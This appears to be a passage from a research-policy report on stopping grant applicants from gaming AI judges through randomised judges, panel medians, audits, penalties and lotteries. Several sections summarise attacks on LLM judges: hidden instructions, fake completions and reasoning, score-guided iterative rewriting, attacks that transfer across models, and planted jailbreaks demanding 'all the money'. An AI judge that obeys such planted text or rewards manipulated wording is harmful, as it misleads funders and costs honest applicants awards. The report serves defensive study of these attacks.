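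Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, applied the idea to the performance ratings of England's National Health Service (NHS). For the first two years of the ratings, hospital managers knew the government's priorities but not exactly how it would assess performance. In the third year, a new regulator published the list of targets before it published the ratings, and some people called for it to reveal the full method before each year began. Bevan and Hood argued that revealing the method in advance would make gaming easier. They cited the perhaps apocryphal story of a Soviet factory that made only enormous nails because its target was set in tonnes. If the manager had not known whether the planners would weigh the nails or count them, making a sensible range of sizes would have been safer.

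The nail factory fits the employer model better than most grants do, because its manager could do somewhat well on both tonnage and number of nails, and each partly measured something the planners wanted. Two AI judges with different tastes in prose don't partly measure merit in the same way.

Bevan and Hood argued from examples and did not measure whether NHS gaming increased when the targets became public. They also warned against relying on chance alone, because managers who can't predict what the assessor wants may become fatalistic and treat assessment as a lottery instead of planning. In *Control Over Bureaucracy* (1995), Hood describes contrived randomness as one of four types of control, alongside competition, mutuality and review, and argues that each tends to cause worse side effects the more an institution relies on it.

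This is a reason for a funder to keep its aims public even if it hides part of its method. It could publish several sets of criteria and tell applicants that it will pick one after the deadline. Applicants would then know everything the funder might value, but not which set it would use to judge them.

### Random assignment of reviewers

Computer science conferences already randomise part of their judging to prevent manipulation. A large conference has thousands of papers and reviewers, and software matches them using the reviewers' past work and their bids for papers they want to review. A dishonest reviewer can bid for a friend's paper to praise it, or for a rival's to reject it. If the software always makes the best match, a reviewer who knows how it works may be able to get the paper they want.

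*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that limits the chance of any particular reviewer being matched with any particular paper. The organisers set a maximum probability for each pair, such as 50%. An algorithm finds the probabilities that give the best matches on average within those limits, then uses them to draw an assignment that gives every paper the right number of reviewers. A reviewer's chance of getting the paper they want can't exceed the limit, however they bid.

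Randomising the matches sacrificed little expertise. On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, limiting every match to a 50% chance kept 90.8% of the highest possible total score for how well reviewers suited their papers. A conference can accept this loss because it usually has several people who could review a paper competently.

Limiting the probability of each individual match isn't enough when reviewers collude. If a paper has three reviewers, two who collude can overrule the third. If each of the two has a 50% chance of getting the paper, the chance that both get it is 25% if the assignments are independent, but could be as high as 50% if they aren't. Jecmen and colleagues show that limiting this joint probability for arbitrary pairs of reviewers is computationally intractable in general. They found an efficient method for a simpler rule, which prevents two reviewers from the same group,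 such as an institution, from reviewing the same paper.

According to Goldberg and colleagues, conferences now randomise which reviewers get which papers to counter collusion rings and stolen reviewer identities. This limits how often dishonest reviewers get the paper they want, even if the organisers don't identify them.

The guarantee holds because the deal is with a particular person, and a friend's promise of a good review doesn't help if somebody else reviews the paper. A funder could likewise assign each application at random to one of two AI models, so that neither has more than a 50% chance of reading it. But an applicant who has found wording that both models like would lose nothing. This limit is as effective as the one on human reviewers only if the manipulation works on one judge and fails on the rest.

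### What can vary in an AI judge

A funder could randomise many parts of an AI judge. Al Masoud and colleagues describe the main ones, including the underlying model, the instructions, the scoring rubric (the guide to how each criterion earns marks), any worked examples, and the method for combining repeated readings. The judge can score applications one at a time, compare them in pairs or rank a whole group. When it compares applications, the order in which it sees them can affect the result, so shuffling them is worthwhile even if nobody is cheating.

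Changing the order does not burden honest applicants, but it defeats only tricks that depend on position. Changing the model may defeat a trick that exploits one model's weaknesses. Changing the rubric alters what earns marks, so it can encourage applicants to strengthen more of the proposal. It may also change which honest applications win.

A funder can create much of the same uncertainty by keeping its one judge secret. CRANE's call did not name the AI tool it might use, so applicants had to guess. In a single round, an applicant who thinks four models are equally likely is in the same position whether the funder has already chosen one or will draw one later. But a secret choice can leak before the deadline, which the funder can prevent by holding the draw afterwards. Over several rounds, applicants may also work out from the winners what a fixed judge scores highly.

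Secrecy is much weaker if applicants can test drafts on the real judge. Li, Xu and colleagues tried this with two versions of a commercial judging service from Alibaba Cloud, which did not reveal its models, instructions or defences. Simple attacks barely changed the scores. The researchers then had another model revise a flawed answer repeatedly, guided only by the scores the service returned, and added long, irrelevant endings. At some lengths the scores rose sharply, although the answer's errors remained. The researchers tested only one answer this way, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often. A funder that scores each application once, after the deadline, gives applicants far less feedback to exploit.

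### Random instructions under attack

In the translation test described earlier, Li, Xu and colleagues gave four small models three widely used sets of instructions. Averaged over three attacks, Llama 3.1 8B failed to choose the good translation over the manipulated one about 1% of the time with one set and 43% with another. The set that was safest for Llama was the worst for Mistral 7B, which failed 62% of the time.

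Variation on this scale can be a reason to avoid random instructions, because a draw gives the average of the options, including the bad ones. If the funder picked one of the three sets at random for each comparison, Llama would fail about 19% of the time, compared with 1% if the funder always used the safest set. Similarly, in the tests of hidden instructions described earlier, picking at random between a resistant model and a vulnerable one would have been worse than always using the resistant one.

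A draw can still help if applicants know the possible instructions and choose the attack that works best against them. Li, Xu and colleagues tested only fixed judges, but their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, let us estimate the effect of a draw. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model failed to choose the good translation. The last column assumes that the applicant knows how the funder chooses the instructions, but not the result of any draw, and uses the most effective of the three attacks.

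| Instructions | Fake completion | Fake reasoning | Combined attack | Applicant's best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 5.0% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| Arena-Hard | 39.2% | 0.8% | 6.3% | 39.2% |
| Google Vertex | 27.5% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 27.5% |
| Any of the three, equally likely | 23.9% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 23.9% |
| Vanilla 72% of the time, Google Vertex 28% | 11.3% | 11.4% | 10.7% | 11.4% |

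Drawing equally among the three sets makes the judge easier to fool than always using the Vanilla set. A weighted draw instead cuts the applicant's best result from 15.8% to 11.4%, because the Vanilla and Google Vertex sets are weak against different attacks. For the other three models, no weighting of the three sets beats the best single one. A funder would therefore need to test its options before randomising, and might find that it should not randomise at all.

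Improving the instructions worked better than choosing among them at random. Li, Xu and colleagues built a fourth set of instructions by changing one component at a time and keeping the changes that made the judge harder to fool. Among other things, the judge now had to write its own translation before assessing the two candidates. With this set, the best of the three attacks succeeded against Qwen only 8.3% of the time. However, another model, OpenChat 3.5, resisted the attacks better with the Arena-Hard set.

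These estimates come from small models judging translations, and the failures may include mistakes the judge would have made without an attack. The estimates also assume that an applicant can use only one of three known attacks. Having more attacks to choose from would help the applicant, and the funder would benefit from more well-tested instructions.

### Rotating judges

Models also mark differently when nobody is attacking them. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score three models' answers to 80 two-part questions, with ten attempts at each question. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were consistently strict, and Llama 3.3 70B was lenient. Some judges also favoured particular models. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers the highest average score of the three models, although the other judges together rated them the weakest. With a single judge, the judge's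 bias accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's overall score.

Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges so that each one marks an equal share of every model's answers. This costs no more than using a single judge. The judges' biases, measured relative to the panel average, then cancel exactly in each model's average score. Assigning judges at random gives some models more than their share of strict judges, so the biases remain as noise. With five judgements per question, rotating the judges reduced the variance of the final average by about 30% to 35% compared with choosing them at random.

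The method works for averages over many answers, but a funder must decide on each application separately. If one model reads each application, rotation sends some applicants to a strict judge and others to a lenient one, and the judges' biases don't cancel out for any individual applicant. In Zhu and colleagues' data, those biases had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 points out of ten, depending on whose answers the judges were marking. The choice of judge could therefore affect an applicant's score about as much as rewriting, which typically adds about a point.

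A funder could correct for differences in strictness by comparing each application only with others that the same model read, but this would not remove a model's preference for certain kinds of text. Zhu and colleagues included no attackers, so their results can't show whether rotation reduces gaming.

The funder could also draw one model for the entire round, so that differences in strictness between models would not affect the ranking. This can also reduce the average number of awards won by gaming. Suppose ten awards go to the highest scores among 100 applications, and 30 applicants use the same trick, which earns a top score from one of four models and does nothing with the others. If the funder draws a model separately for each application, about 7.5 gamed applications get top scores, and they win 7.3 of the ten awards on average. If it draws one model for everyone, there is a 25% chance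 that all 30 get top scores and win all ten awards, and a 75% chance that they win none. The average falls to 2.5 awards because, when the trick works, all 30 applicants are competing for the same ten awards.

With only five cheats, the average is 1.25 awards either way. Drawing one model for the round is better against widespread use of the same trick, but it carries a one in four risk of losing the whole round. If the cheats use different tricks that work on different models, some of them will succeed whichever model the funder draws.

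### Tricks that work on every judge

Choosing the judge at random protects a funder only to the extent that tricks that work on one model fail on others. A trick that works on 90% of the models in the pool has a 90% chance of working on one picked at random. But some attacks depend on a particular model. Li, Xu and colleagues found that attacks designed using a model's internal workings, or by searching for effective words, transferred poorly to other models. On average, they did not raise the scores once the researchers had allowed for changes in the quality of the text. An applicant who used such an attack might lose all its benefit if the funder changed the model.

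Simpler attacks transferred much better. One that combined several standard tricks was the most effective of the 15 on all four judges in the main comparison, whether the judges scored texts singly or compared them. It raised the score about 95% of the time. Choosing randomly among those four judges would have done almost nothing to stop it, although many of the increases may have been small. In the experiments described earlier, hidden instructions refined on one AI reviewer also worked on others.

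Rewriting probably transfers well between judges too, because many of its gains come from presenting the work more persuasively rather than exploiting a fault in one model. Language models learn from much of the same text and may share many preferences, so varying only the model's name or version may add little variety. Using judges that disagree about what makes a good proposal would help more, but the funder would then have to explain why applicants faced different standards.

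Applicants can also prepare for the whole pool. If a funder might use any of four models, an applicant can score each draft with all four and keep the changes that raise the average score. At £100 of effort per model, this costs £400, which is little compared with a £50,000 award. Hiding the pool makes this harder, but there are so few leading models that an applicant can guess most of them.

Research on image recognition suggests that applicants might still be able to game randomised judging. Attackers can make a computer misidentify a picture by altering it in ways that people hardly notice. Some researchers tried to prevent this by randomly resizing or otherwise changing the picture before the computer classified it, so that the attacker's alterations would no longer work. Attackers responded by testing their alterations against many random versions and keeping those that worked on average.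 This method defeated several defences that had looked strong against ordinary attacks. An applicant who revises a proposal against a pool of AI judges is using the same method.

Grant applicants usually have less access to the judge than attackers on image classifiers, who could often run the defence as many times as they liked and calculate how each small change would affect the result. Applicants usually have neither the funder's exact instructions nor its scores. But they can approximate the judge with public models, and they don't need an exact copy for ordinary persuasive writing.

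### One judge at random or the median of several

A funder could have several models score every application and use the median score, instead of drawing one judge at random. A trick that gets a top score from only one of five models would then have little effect if the others agree, whereas a random draw would give it a one in five chance of success.

The median is worse for the funder than a random choice of model when a trick works on most of the models. If the trick fools three of the five, it has a 60% chance of success under a random choice, but the median is certain to be one of the inflated scores. The table shows the chance that a trick succeeds when the funder draws its judges from a large pool, assuming that each fooled model gives a top score.

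| Share of models the trick fools | One model at random | Median of three | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 25% | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |

Panels and random judging therefore both work best against tricks that exploit one model's weaknesses, and offer little protection against tricks that work on nearly every model. If persuasive rewriting adds a point to every model's score, it adds a point to the panel's median and to the score from any single judge.

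The choice between the median and the mean depends on the kind of manipulation. Goldberg and colleagues note that changing one score can move the median by as much as that score changed. For example, if the scores out of ten are 2, 2, 2, 8 and 8 and a trick raises one of the 2s to 8, the median jumps from 2 to 8, while the mean rises only from 4.4 to 5.6. The median is safer when the judges broadly agree. If four honest scores lie between 4 and 5 and a trick raises the fifth from 4 to 10, the median stays between 4 and 5, but the mean rises by 1.2 points.

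Another advantage of a panel over a single random judge is that the funder can see when its members disagree. If one model gives an application nearly full marks and the other four give it low ones, a person can read it before the funder makes an award. Some of those applications will be honest but unusual. A trick that fools every model produces no such disagreement, so the funder would have to find it some other way.

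## Do random checks with penalties deter gaming better than random awards?

A trick that fools every AI judge may still fail when a person examines the application, phones the named collaborators and asks for the data behind the preliminary results. Most funders lack the time to do this for every application, but they can do it for some and penalise any cheating they find. The penalty leaves an applicant who is caught worse off than if they had been honest, whereas an applicant who games the judge and then loses a draw has wasted only the effort.

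### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a funder offers awards of £50,000 and checks 20% of applications at random, and each check catches 80% of cheats. A cheat then has a 0.16 chance of getting caught (0.2 × 0.8), which means losing any award and paying a penalty. For an applicant who has no chance of winning honestly and can game the judge at almost no cost, cheating stops paying on average when

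0.16 × penalty > 0.84 × gain in selection probability × £50,000

If gaming guarantees an award, the right-hand side is £42,000, so the penalty must exceed £262,500. If gaming gives only a one-in-four chance in a draw, the right-hand side falls to £10,500 and the penalty must exceed about £65,600. The draw reduces what a cheat can expect to win but not the risk of a penalty, because the funder may also check applications that lose. The draw and the checks therefore deter gaming more together than either does alone.

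The funder could instead wait until it has chosen its provisional winners and check all of them. If gaming gives an applicant a chance *s* of becoming a provisional winner, the average gain from cheating is

*s* × (0.2 × £50,000 − 0.8 × penalty)

This is negative if the penalty exceeds £12,500, whatever the value of *s*. A draw no longer affects the required penalty, because it reduces the chance of winning and the chance of facing a check by the same proportion.

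It takes even less to deter applicants who might have won honestly. In the earlier draw from the top 40, someone with a 60% chance of reaching the pool honestly has a 15% chance of an award. Cheating could raise their chance of provisionally winning to 25%, but only a fifth of cheats pass the check, so their chance of keeping the award would be 5%. They would do better to stay honest even if there were no penalty.

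For a funder with few awards, checking the winners is also less work. With ten awards and 100 applications, the funder makes ten checks instead of 20, and the number doesn't grow just because AI brings in more applications. A funder with a thousand awards might have to check only a sample of winners. The penalty would then have to rise to £75,000 if it checks half of them, or £262,500 if it checks a fifth, with or without a draw.

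Checking winners also keeps some gamed applications from winning, even if it deters nobody. Suppose 30 of the 100 applicants cheat and get maximum scores. Checking 20 applicants at random would catch about five of the cheats, and the other 25 could still take all ten awards under strict ranking. If the funder instead checks every provisional winner and replaces those who fail, cheats keep about six awards under strict ranking and 3.6 in a draw from the top 40. But the funder would need about 34 checks to fill the ten places under strict ranking, and about 25 with the draw.

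The required penalty depends heavily on how often a check can prove cheating, as the table shows for a £50,000 award.

| Share of cheats a check catches | 20% of applications checked, gaming guarantees an award | 20% of applications checked, gaming buys a one-in-four chance | Every provisional winner checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | £213,000 | £53,300 | £2,600 |
| 80% | £262,500 | £65,600 | £12,500 |
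| 50% | £450,000 | £112,500 | £50,000 |
| 10% | £2,450,000 | £612,500 | £450,000 |

A check might come close to the top row for hidden text. For persuasive overstatement, the bottom row may be more realistic.

### Random audits of public money

Governments have tested random audits on officials who spend public money. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages building roads with grants that were typically around $8,800. Before construction began, he told a random selection of the villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The rest faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village reported spending.

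Under the usual odds, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. The estimate for roads alone is imprecise, and one method of analysis puts the difference at only 4.8 percentage points. When Olken included smaller projects built alongside the roads, the difference was about nine points whichever method he used. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce the missing spending, because the effect was similar whether auditors visited during construction or only afterwards.

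Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors found problems in 90% of the audited villages, but these were mostly procedural breaches, such as incomplete receipts, rather than proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare. The main penalty was social, because the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

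Some of the wrongdoing may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not examine. Relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the project for pay, compared with an average of 30% for all households. A funder that checked only for hidden text might similarly push applicants towards rewriting.

Brazil has used a public lottery to choose municipalities for audit since 2003. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, worked with the federal audit agency to raise the chance of an audit for 120 randomly chosen municipalities. In May 2009 the agency told their mayors that it would audit 30 of the 120 a year later, a 25% chance, compared with about 5% a year elsewhere. The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about 10 percentage points, and the share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about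 15.

The same increase in risk had no detectable effect on health services, although patients continued to report absent doctors and closed clinics. Zamboni and Litschig suggest two reasons. Officials have to document each step of a purchase, so auditors can prove wrongdoing, whereas a clinic's staff can dispute a patient's complaint. Corrupt purchasing can also lead to prison, but health workers who neglect their duties risk at most their jobs. Hidden text in an application resembles corrupt purchasing because the file itself is evidence. An inflated claim about a project's importance is more like neglect at a clinic, because the applicant can dispute that it was inflated.

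An audit can also affect behaviour years later. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared Brazilian municipalities that had been audited before with others being audited for the first time. Both groups had faced the same odds of selection in the latest lottery, but corruption was about 8% lower in those audited before. Mayors also seem to have learned from audits nearby. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%. A funder that wants applicants to take its checks seriously should therefore publish how many it makes and what they find.

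Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction to the expected legal costs of corruption. In their model, raising those costs by 10% would cut corruption by 9.8%. Raising the chance of an audit by 10% would cut it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. More frequent checks can therefore partly make up for weak penalties, but the earlier audits did not reduce mismanagement that fell short of corruption.

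None of these studies compares audits with awarding the money by lot, so they can't show which deters more. They do show that people respond to random checks, but when proof is hard to get, people respond less than the simple sum predicts. A grant funder has an advantage over the auditors in these studies because it can check a winner before paying anything, whereas the auditors examined money that officials had already received.

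### What a funder can do to a cheat

A funder usually can't fine applicants, but it can withdraw an award, ban the applicant from later calls and report misconduct to their employer. For someone with a 10% chance of a £50,000 award each year, a three-year ban costs £15,000 on average. That is enough to deter cheating if the funder checks every winner and catches 80% of cheats, but far too little if it checks only 20% of applications. Applicants who could never win honestly lose the least from a ban and gain the most from gaming.

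Damage to reputation may matter more, especially to a researcher whose job depends on being trusted. The sums above also count the whole award as personal gain, although a grant mostly pays for research. If winning is worth only £10,000 to the applicant personally, every penalty in the table falls by four-fifths.

Heavy penalties are harder to justify when checks can go wrong. An applicant may not know that a co-author has added a hidden instruction, and an examiner may mistake honest optimism for deceit. Suppose 5% of applicants cheat, and checks catch 80% of them but wrongly accuse 2% of honest applicants. In 1,000 random checks, the funder would correctly accuse 40 people and wrongly accuse 19, so nearly a third of those accused would be innocent.

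The risk of a false accusation could put honest people off applying. With random checks on 20% of applications and a penalty of £262,500, an honest applicant with a 10% chance of winning would lose £1,070 on average through false accusations, out of an expected award of £5,000. If the funder checked only winners and set the penalty at £12,500, the average loss would be £125. A right of reply would also help. In Brazil, mayors have five working days to comment on a draft audit report, and the auditors must explain whether they accept the mayor's justification.

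Overstatement is difficult to punish fairly, because a funder would have to show that the applicant knew a claim was exaggerated. The funder can instead treat the check as a second opinion. If human experts find a provisional winner's proposal much weaker than the AI judge did, the funder can decline to confirm the award without accusing anyone of misconduct. If the experts caught 80% of overstated proposals, the average gain from gaming would fall from £50,000 to £10,000, or to £2,500 in a draw with a one-in-four chance of winning. Even £2,500 is far more than the £100 that rewriting might cost.

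Interviews can serve the same purpose, and UKRI plans to use them to verify higher-risk awards. Applicants have to explain the project themselves and answer questions they may not have prepared for, which is difficult if a model wrote a plan they don't understand. However, interviews favour confident speakers, and interviewers are unlikely to find fabricated data unless they also ask to see the records.

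### Buterin's warning and the Deep Funding experiment

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed combining human checks with competition among AI models. He warned in a post on 13 September 2025 that if an AI allocates funding, applicants will plant a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) and a demand for "all the money" wherever the AI might read them, as quoted in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*. He was responding to a demonstration that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data, according to *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against 'Naive AI Governance,' Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative* (Richardson, 2025).

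Buterin would replace the single AI with an open market where anyone can submit a model, with spot checks and a human jury to evaluate the results. He argued that this would provide a variety of models and give their builders and outside speculators a financial reason to find and fix problems quickly. He also recognised that gaming can be subtler than a jailbreak. AMBCrypto quotes him comparing its milder forms to "wearing a suit to look impressive and trustworthy" while defrauding people.

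A fund called Deep Funding was already trying a version of this idea to support the open-source software that Ethereum relies on. Buterin provided the first $250,000, according to Gitcoin, a platform that runs funding rounds for such software. Of this, $170,000 was for the software projects, $40,000 for the AI model that best matched the jury's spot checks, and $40,000 for the best open-source models.

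In Deep Funding's later design, model builders bet on how valuable a jury would judge each project to be, and the market prices determine how much each project receives. The jury evaluates only some projects. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that for some bets, traders do not know in advance which projects the jury will evaluate, so they have to take all of them seriously. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it or pay for the jury to evaluate the project. Yeung and colleagues expect paid evaluations to be rare, because the threat of one should discourage manipulation.

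*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a progress report on a $350,000 round for 98 projects, gives an example of how a project could lose money by gaming. The project is due $35,000 and should pass 20% of it ($7,000) to other software it relies on. It could try to keep everything by buying tokens that bet on its own originality until their price reached $1. If the jury then judged its originality to be 80%, each token would pay only 80 cents.

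However, the project would lose at most 20 cents a token, so it would have to buy at least 35,000 tokens to lose the extra $7,000. The deterrent therefore depends on other traders betting heavily against the project. Model builders had placed only about $1,500 in trades when the progress report appeared, although they had put over $10,000 into an earlier trial. The round was still open, and the report does not measure gaming.

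Finding people to do the checks has been difficult. Allan Niemerg, who developed the jury's software, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that only about 20 people completed the whole process in the roughly three months after the new version opened to the public in December 2025. He concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, and suggested making participation a condition of funding. That would produce more evaluations, but from people with a stake in the result. He also reports that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects should rank higher. The software shows jurors an AI model's recommendation before they decide, so their check may repeat the model's mistakes.

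Deep Funding's most useful defence against overstatement is that a manipulator can lose money without anyone proving dishonesty. This would be hard to copy in an ordinary grant competition, because Deep Funding's traders and jurors can inspect finished, public code, whereas grant proposals are usually confidential and describe work not yet done.

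## What does a lottery cost in quality, fairness and public trust?

Random checks do little harm to honest applicants unless an examiner makes a mistake, but under a lottery some of them miss out on a grant because an excellent proposal can lose the draw to an adequate one. How much this matters depends on how much the proposals in the pool differ in merit. Funders rarely find out, because they seldom follow the projects they reject. However, some have picked part of their winners by judgement and the rest by lot, which allows the two groups to be compared.

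### Drawn projects and chosen projects

In the Volkswagen Foundation's scheme for bold research ideas, a jury and a lottery each chose 15 to 20 projects a year. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, an article on the Foundation's website, reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications and that the groups did not differ in their number of patent applications. At a meeting of funders described in DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, Ulrike Bischler, who ran the scheme, said the two groups also had similar later funding and careers. She concluded that the lottery had made the winners more diverse without lowering quality.

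The groups were small, however. Four rounds would have given the jury 60 to 80 choices. The draw also picked some of those, so the lottery alone probably added about 50 projects. With 70 projects in one group and 50 in the other, the true publication rates could differ by about 18 percentage points in either direction. Publication is also a crude measure, because a minor article counts as much as a breakthrough, and the scheme existed to find breakthroughs.

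Austria's 1000 Ideas programme has a similar design. It pays up to about €175,000 for two years of high-risk basic research, and reviewers don't see applicants' names. Two board members of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) score each application. An international jury then picks some for immediate funding and declares others worthy of funding. The board draws lots among the second group to choose about as many winners as the jury picked. The programme made 107 awards from 1,135 applications in five calls between 2020 and 2025.

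*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared the programme's winners with unsuccessful applicants and with holders of FWF's standard grants. Citations to the winners' later work varied more than for the standard grants (a standard deviation of 3.0 against 2.5, on a field-adjusted measure), but were not reliably higher on average. Riskier research should produce that pattern. This analysis treats all the winners as one group, so it can't show whether projects picked by lottery did as well as those picked by the jury.

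Vingre and colleagues also conclude that the lottery favours researchers with unconventional records. Among applicants in the draw, more highly cited researchers won less often, and researchers who combined disciplines in unusual ways won more often. A fair draw can't favour anyone in the pool, so these differences probably come from luck in a small number of draws, or from odds that changed between years. A draw can stop a jury from favouring well-cited researchers, but outside the draw, past citations made almost no difference to success.

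The jury doesn't seem to have avoided risk either. Among survey respondents, 57% of those the jury chose outright strongly agreed that their idea was risky, compared with 46% of those who entered the draw, though the two groups together had only 69 people.

### A draw after a weak screen

The Volkswagen Foundation drew lots only after human reviewers had screened the applications twice. It received more than 5,000 applications over eight funding rounds, and in the lottery years roughly one in ten entered the draw. If nearly all of those were good, drawing lots among them could do little harm to quality. An AI judge that rejects only the lower half of the field leaves a pool of much more mixed quality.

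A simple model separates the effect of the screen from the effect of the draw. Suppose scores and merit both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*. If the funder takes the top 10% by score, the winners' average merit is 1.75 × *r* standard deviations above that of all applicants. If it draws the same number at random from the top 40%, the average is 0.97 × *r*. The loss from the draw is therefore about

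0.79 × *r*

The table uses the correlations estimated earlier for Gemma and for a single human reviewer, and adds a hypothetical panel that judges much better than either.

| Judge | Correlation with merit | Average merit, top 10% funded | Average merit, draw from top 40% | Loss from the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| One human reviewer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
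| Very accurate panel | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

A lottery sacrifices no quality only if the scores carry no information, and the loss grows as the judge improves. A draw after a weak AI screen sacrifices less than a draw after a good panel, but only because the AI's ranking was less informative to begin with. If a funder found that drawn and top-ranked projects did equally well after an AI screen, the AI might have failed to pick good projects in either group.

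### When ranking beats chance

Sceptics at a Volkswagen Foundation conference in 2022 argued that funding without judging scientific quality risks becoming arbitrary. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) offers evidence for their view from real decisions at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The study covers 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. It uses how each paper's citations after two years ranked among that year's submissions to assess which papers the organisers should have accepted with a few more places.

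With extra places equal to 10% of the papers accepted that year, the rejected papers with the highest average review scores finished 6.6 percentile points higher than papers drawn by lottery from all the rejected papers would have. That difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% interval 4.1 to 8.7 points). With extra places equal to 1%, the advantage was 10.7 points.

Wang also tested the idea behind a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Ranking papers by how far the keenest reviewer's score exceeded the others', after adjusting for the average score, did no better than the lottery. A funder with several AI judges should therefore hesitate before backing an application that only one of them likes, especially since a trick that works on only one model also produces a high score from a single judge.

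The comparison is somewhat unfair to lotteries. Wang's lottery drew from every rejected paper, including very poor ones that a partial lottery would have excluded first. Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of the papers. Finished papers are also probably easier to judge than plans, and most of these papers had scores from at least three reviewers.

Defenders of lotteries usually reply that small differences in score were already arbitrary. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, which found that 59% would have missed out under some other selection of reviewers. At the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, review scores barely predicted which of 6,873 funded grants would lead to a highly cited paper. Using scores to pick the more successful of two grants would have been right 52% of the time. When extra money allowed the institute to fund 165 grants below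 its usual cutoff, they earned about as many citations per dollar as those above it.

But most studies of this kind cover only funded grants, which have already passed the same review and have similar scores. Weak prediction within that group doesn't show that scores are useless across all applications. Wang's data include the rejected papers, and in those data the scores were informative.

Both findings fit the earlier point that a draw reduces quality only slightly among close competitors, and more when it includes applications that the scores can separate. But the *f/q* limit is only useful when the pool is wide, so the draws that reduce quality least also give a funder the least protection against manipulated scores.

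### Letting favourites skip the draw

Funders often try to limit the loss by funding the best applications outright. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, simulated what this does. Their model panel scores 100 proposals with some random error and some bias towards a characteristic that ought not to matter, such as the applicant's gender. They then apply different rules to the same proposals and measure the results in three ways:

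- how closely the awards match what the same panel would have decided with unlimited time and no bias
- how weakly the awards depend on the irrelevant characteristic
- how evenly the awards are spread over the proposals when the selection runs many times

Ordinary peer review was the most accurate but the least fair by both measures of fairness. A lottery used only to break ties hardly differed from it in accuracy or bias. Drawing lots among all fundable proposals was much less accurate but much fairer by both measures.

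When favourites bypassed the draw, the result depended almost entirely on the share of awards the draw decided. The scheme behaved like peer review when that share was 10% and like a lottery among all fundable proposals when it was 90%. Funders that announce the same kind of partial lottery can therefore run very different competitions. The draw settles about half the awards in the Austrian scheme but only a few in the Swiss one. Feliciani and colleagues found no literature that explained or evaluated how funders choose this share, and they recommend that funders tell applicants what it is.

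The simulations did not include gaming, but it would enter the model much as bias does. In the main example, the irrelevant characteristic adds up to 0.2 to a score between 0 and 1, and a successful rewrite raises an AI judge's score by a similar amount. A draw weakens the link between that advantage and an award, whether the advantage comes from bias or gaming. But the simulated applicants can't respond to the rule, so the model doesn't show whether a lottery would lead fewer people to game their scores.

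The measures also don't determine what a funder should want. Under the third measure, spreading awards evenly over all proposals counts as fair even if some proposals are weak or dishonest.

### What strong honest applicants lose

The table uses the earlier example of ten awards for 100 applications. It shows how the strongest honest applicants fare, and the average merit of the winners, if some of the 100 get maximum scores by gaming. It assumes that the judge is as accurate as Gemma, that the cheats' proposals are of average merit, and that the rule doesn't change how many people cheat. Merit is in standard deviations above the average applicant.

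| Cheats | Average chance for ten best honest applicants, ranking | Same, draw from top 40 | Average merit of winners, ranking | Same, draw from top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0% | 25% | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Once about six of the 100 applicants cheat, the draw picks better winners on average than the ranking does. A more accurate judge wouldn't change that number, because it would raise both averages in the same proportion. If the cheats' proposals were worse than average, it would take fewer cheats for the draw to do better.

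The ten best honest applicants are better off with the draw only if at least eight people cheat. If six or seven cheat, the draw gives the funder better projects but leaves those ten worse off. The honest applicants ranked 11th to 30th gain from the draw in every row, since strict ranking would give them nothing.

The draw also changes which honest applicants lose out to cheats. Under strict ranking, five cheats displace the honest applicants in sixth to tenth place, while the first five keep their awards. In the draw, everyone in the pool has the same chance of an award, so even the honest applicant with the best proposal can lose out.

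Whether that applicant has a complaint depends on how much luck there was in coming first. *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre's summary of the Austrian evaluation for the Research on Research Institute, reports that many interviewees saw "hidden randomness" in ordinary peer review and thought a lottery merely made it explicit. This is a good reply to applicants near the funding line, since another panel might well have reversed their order.

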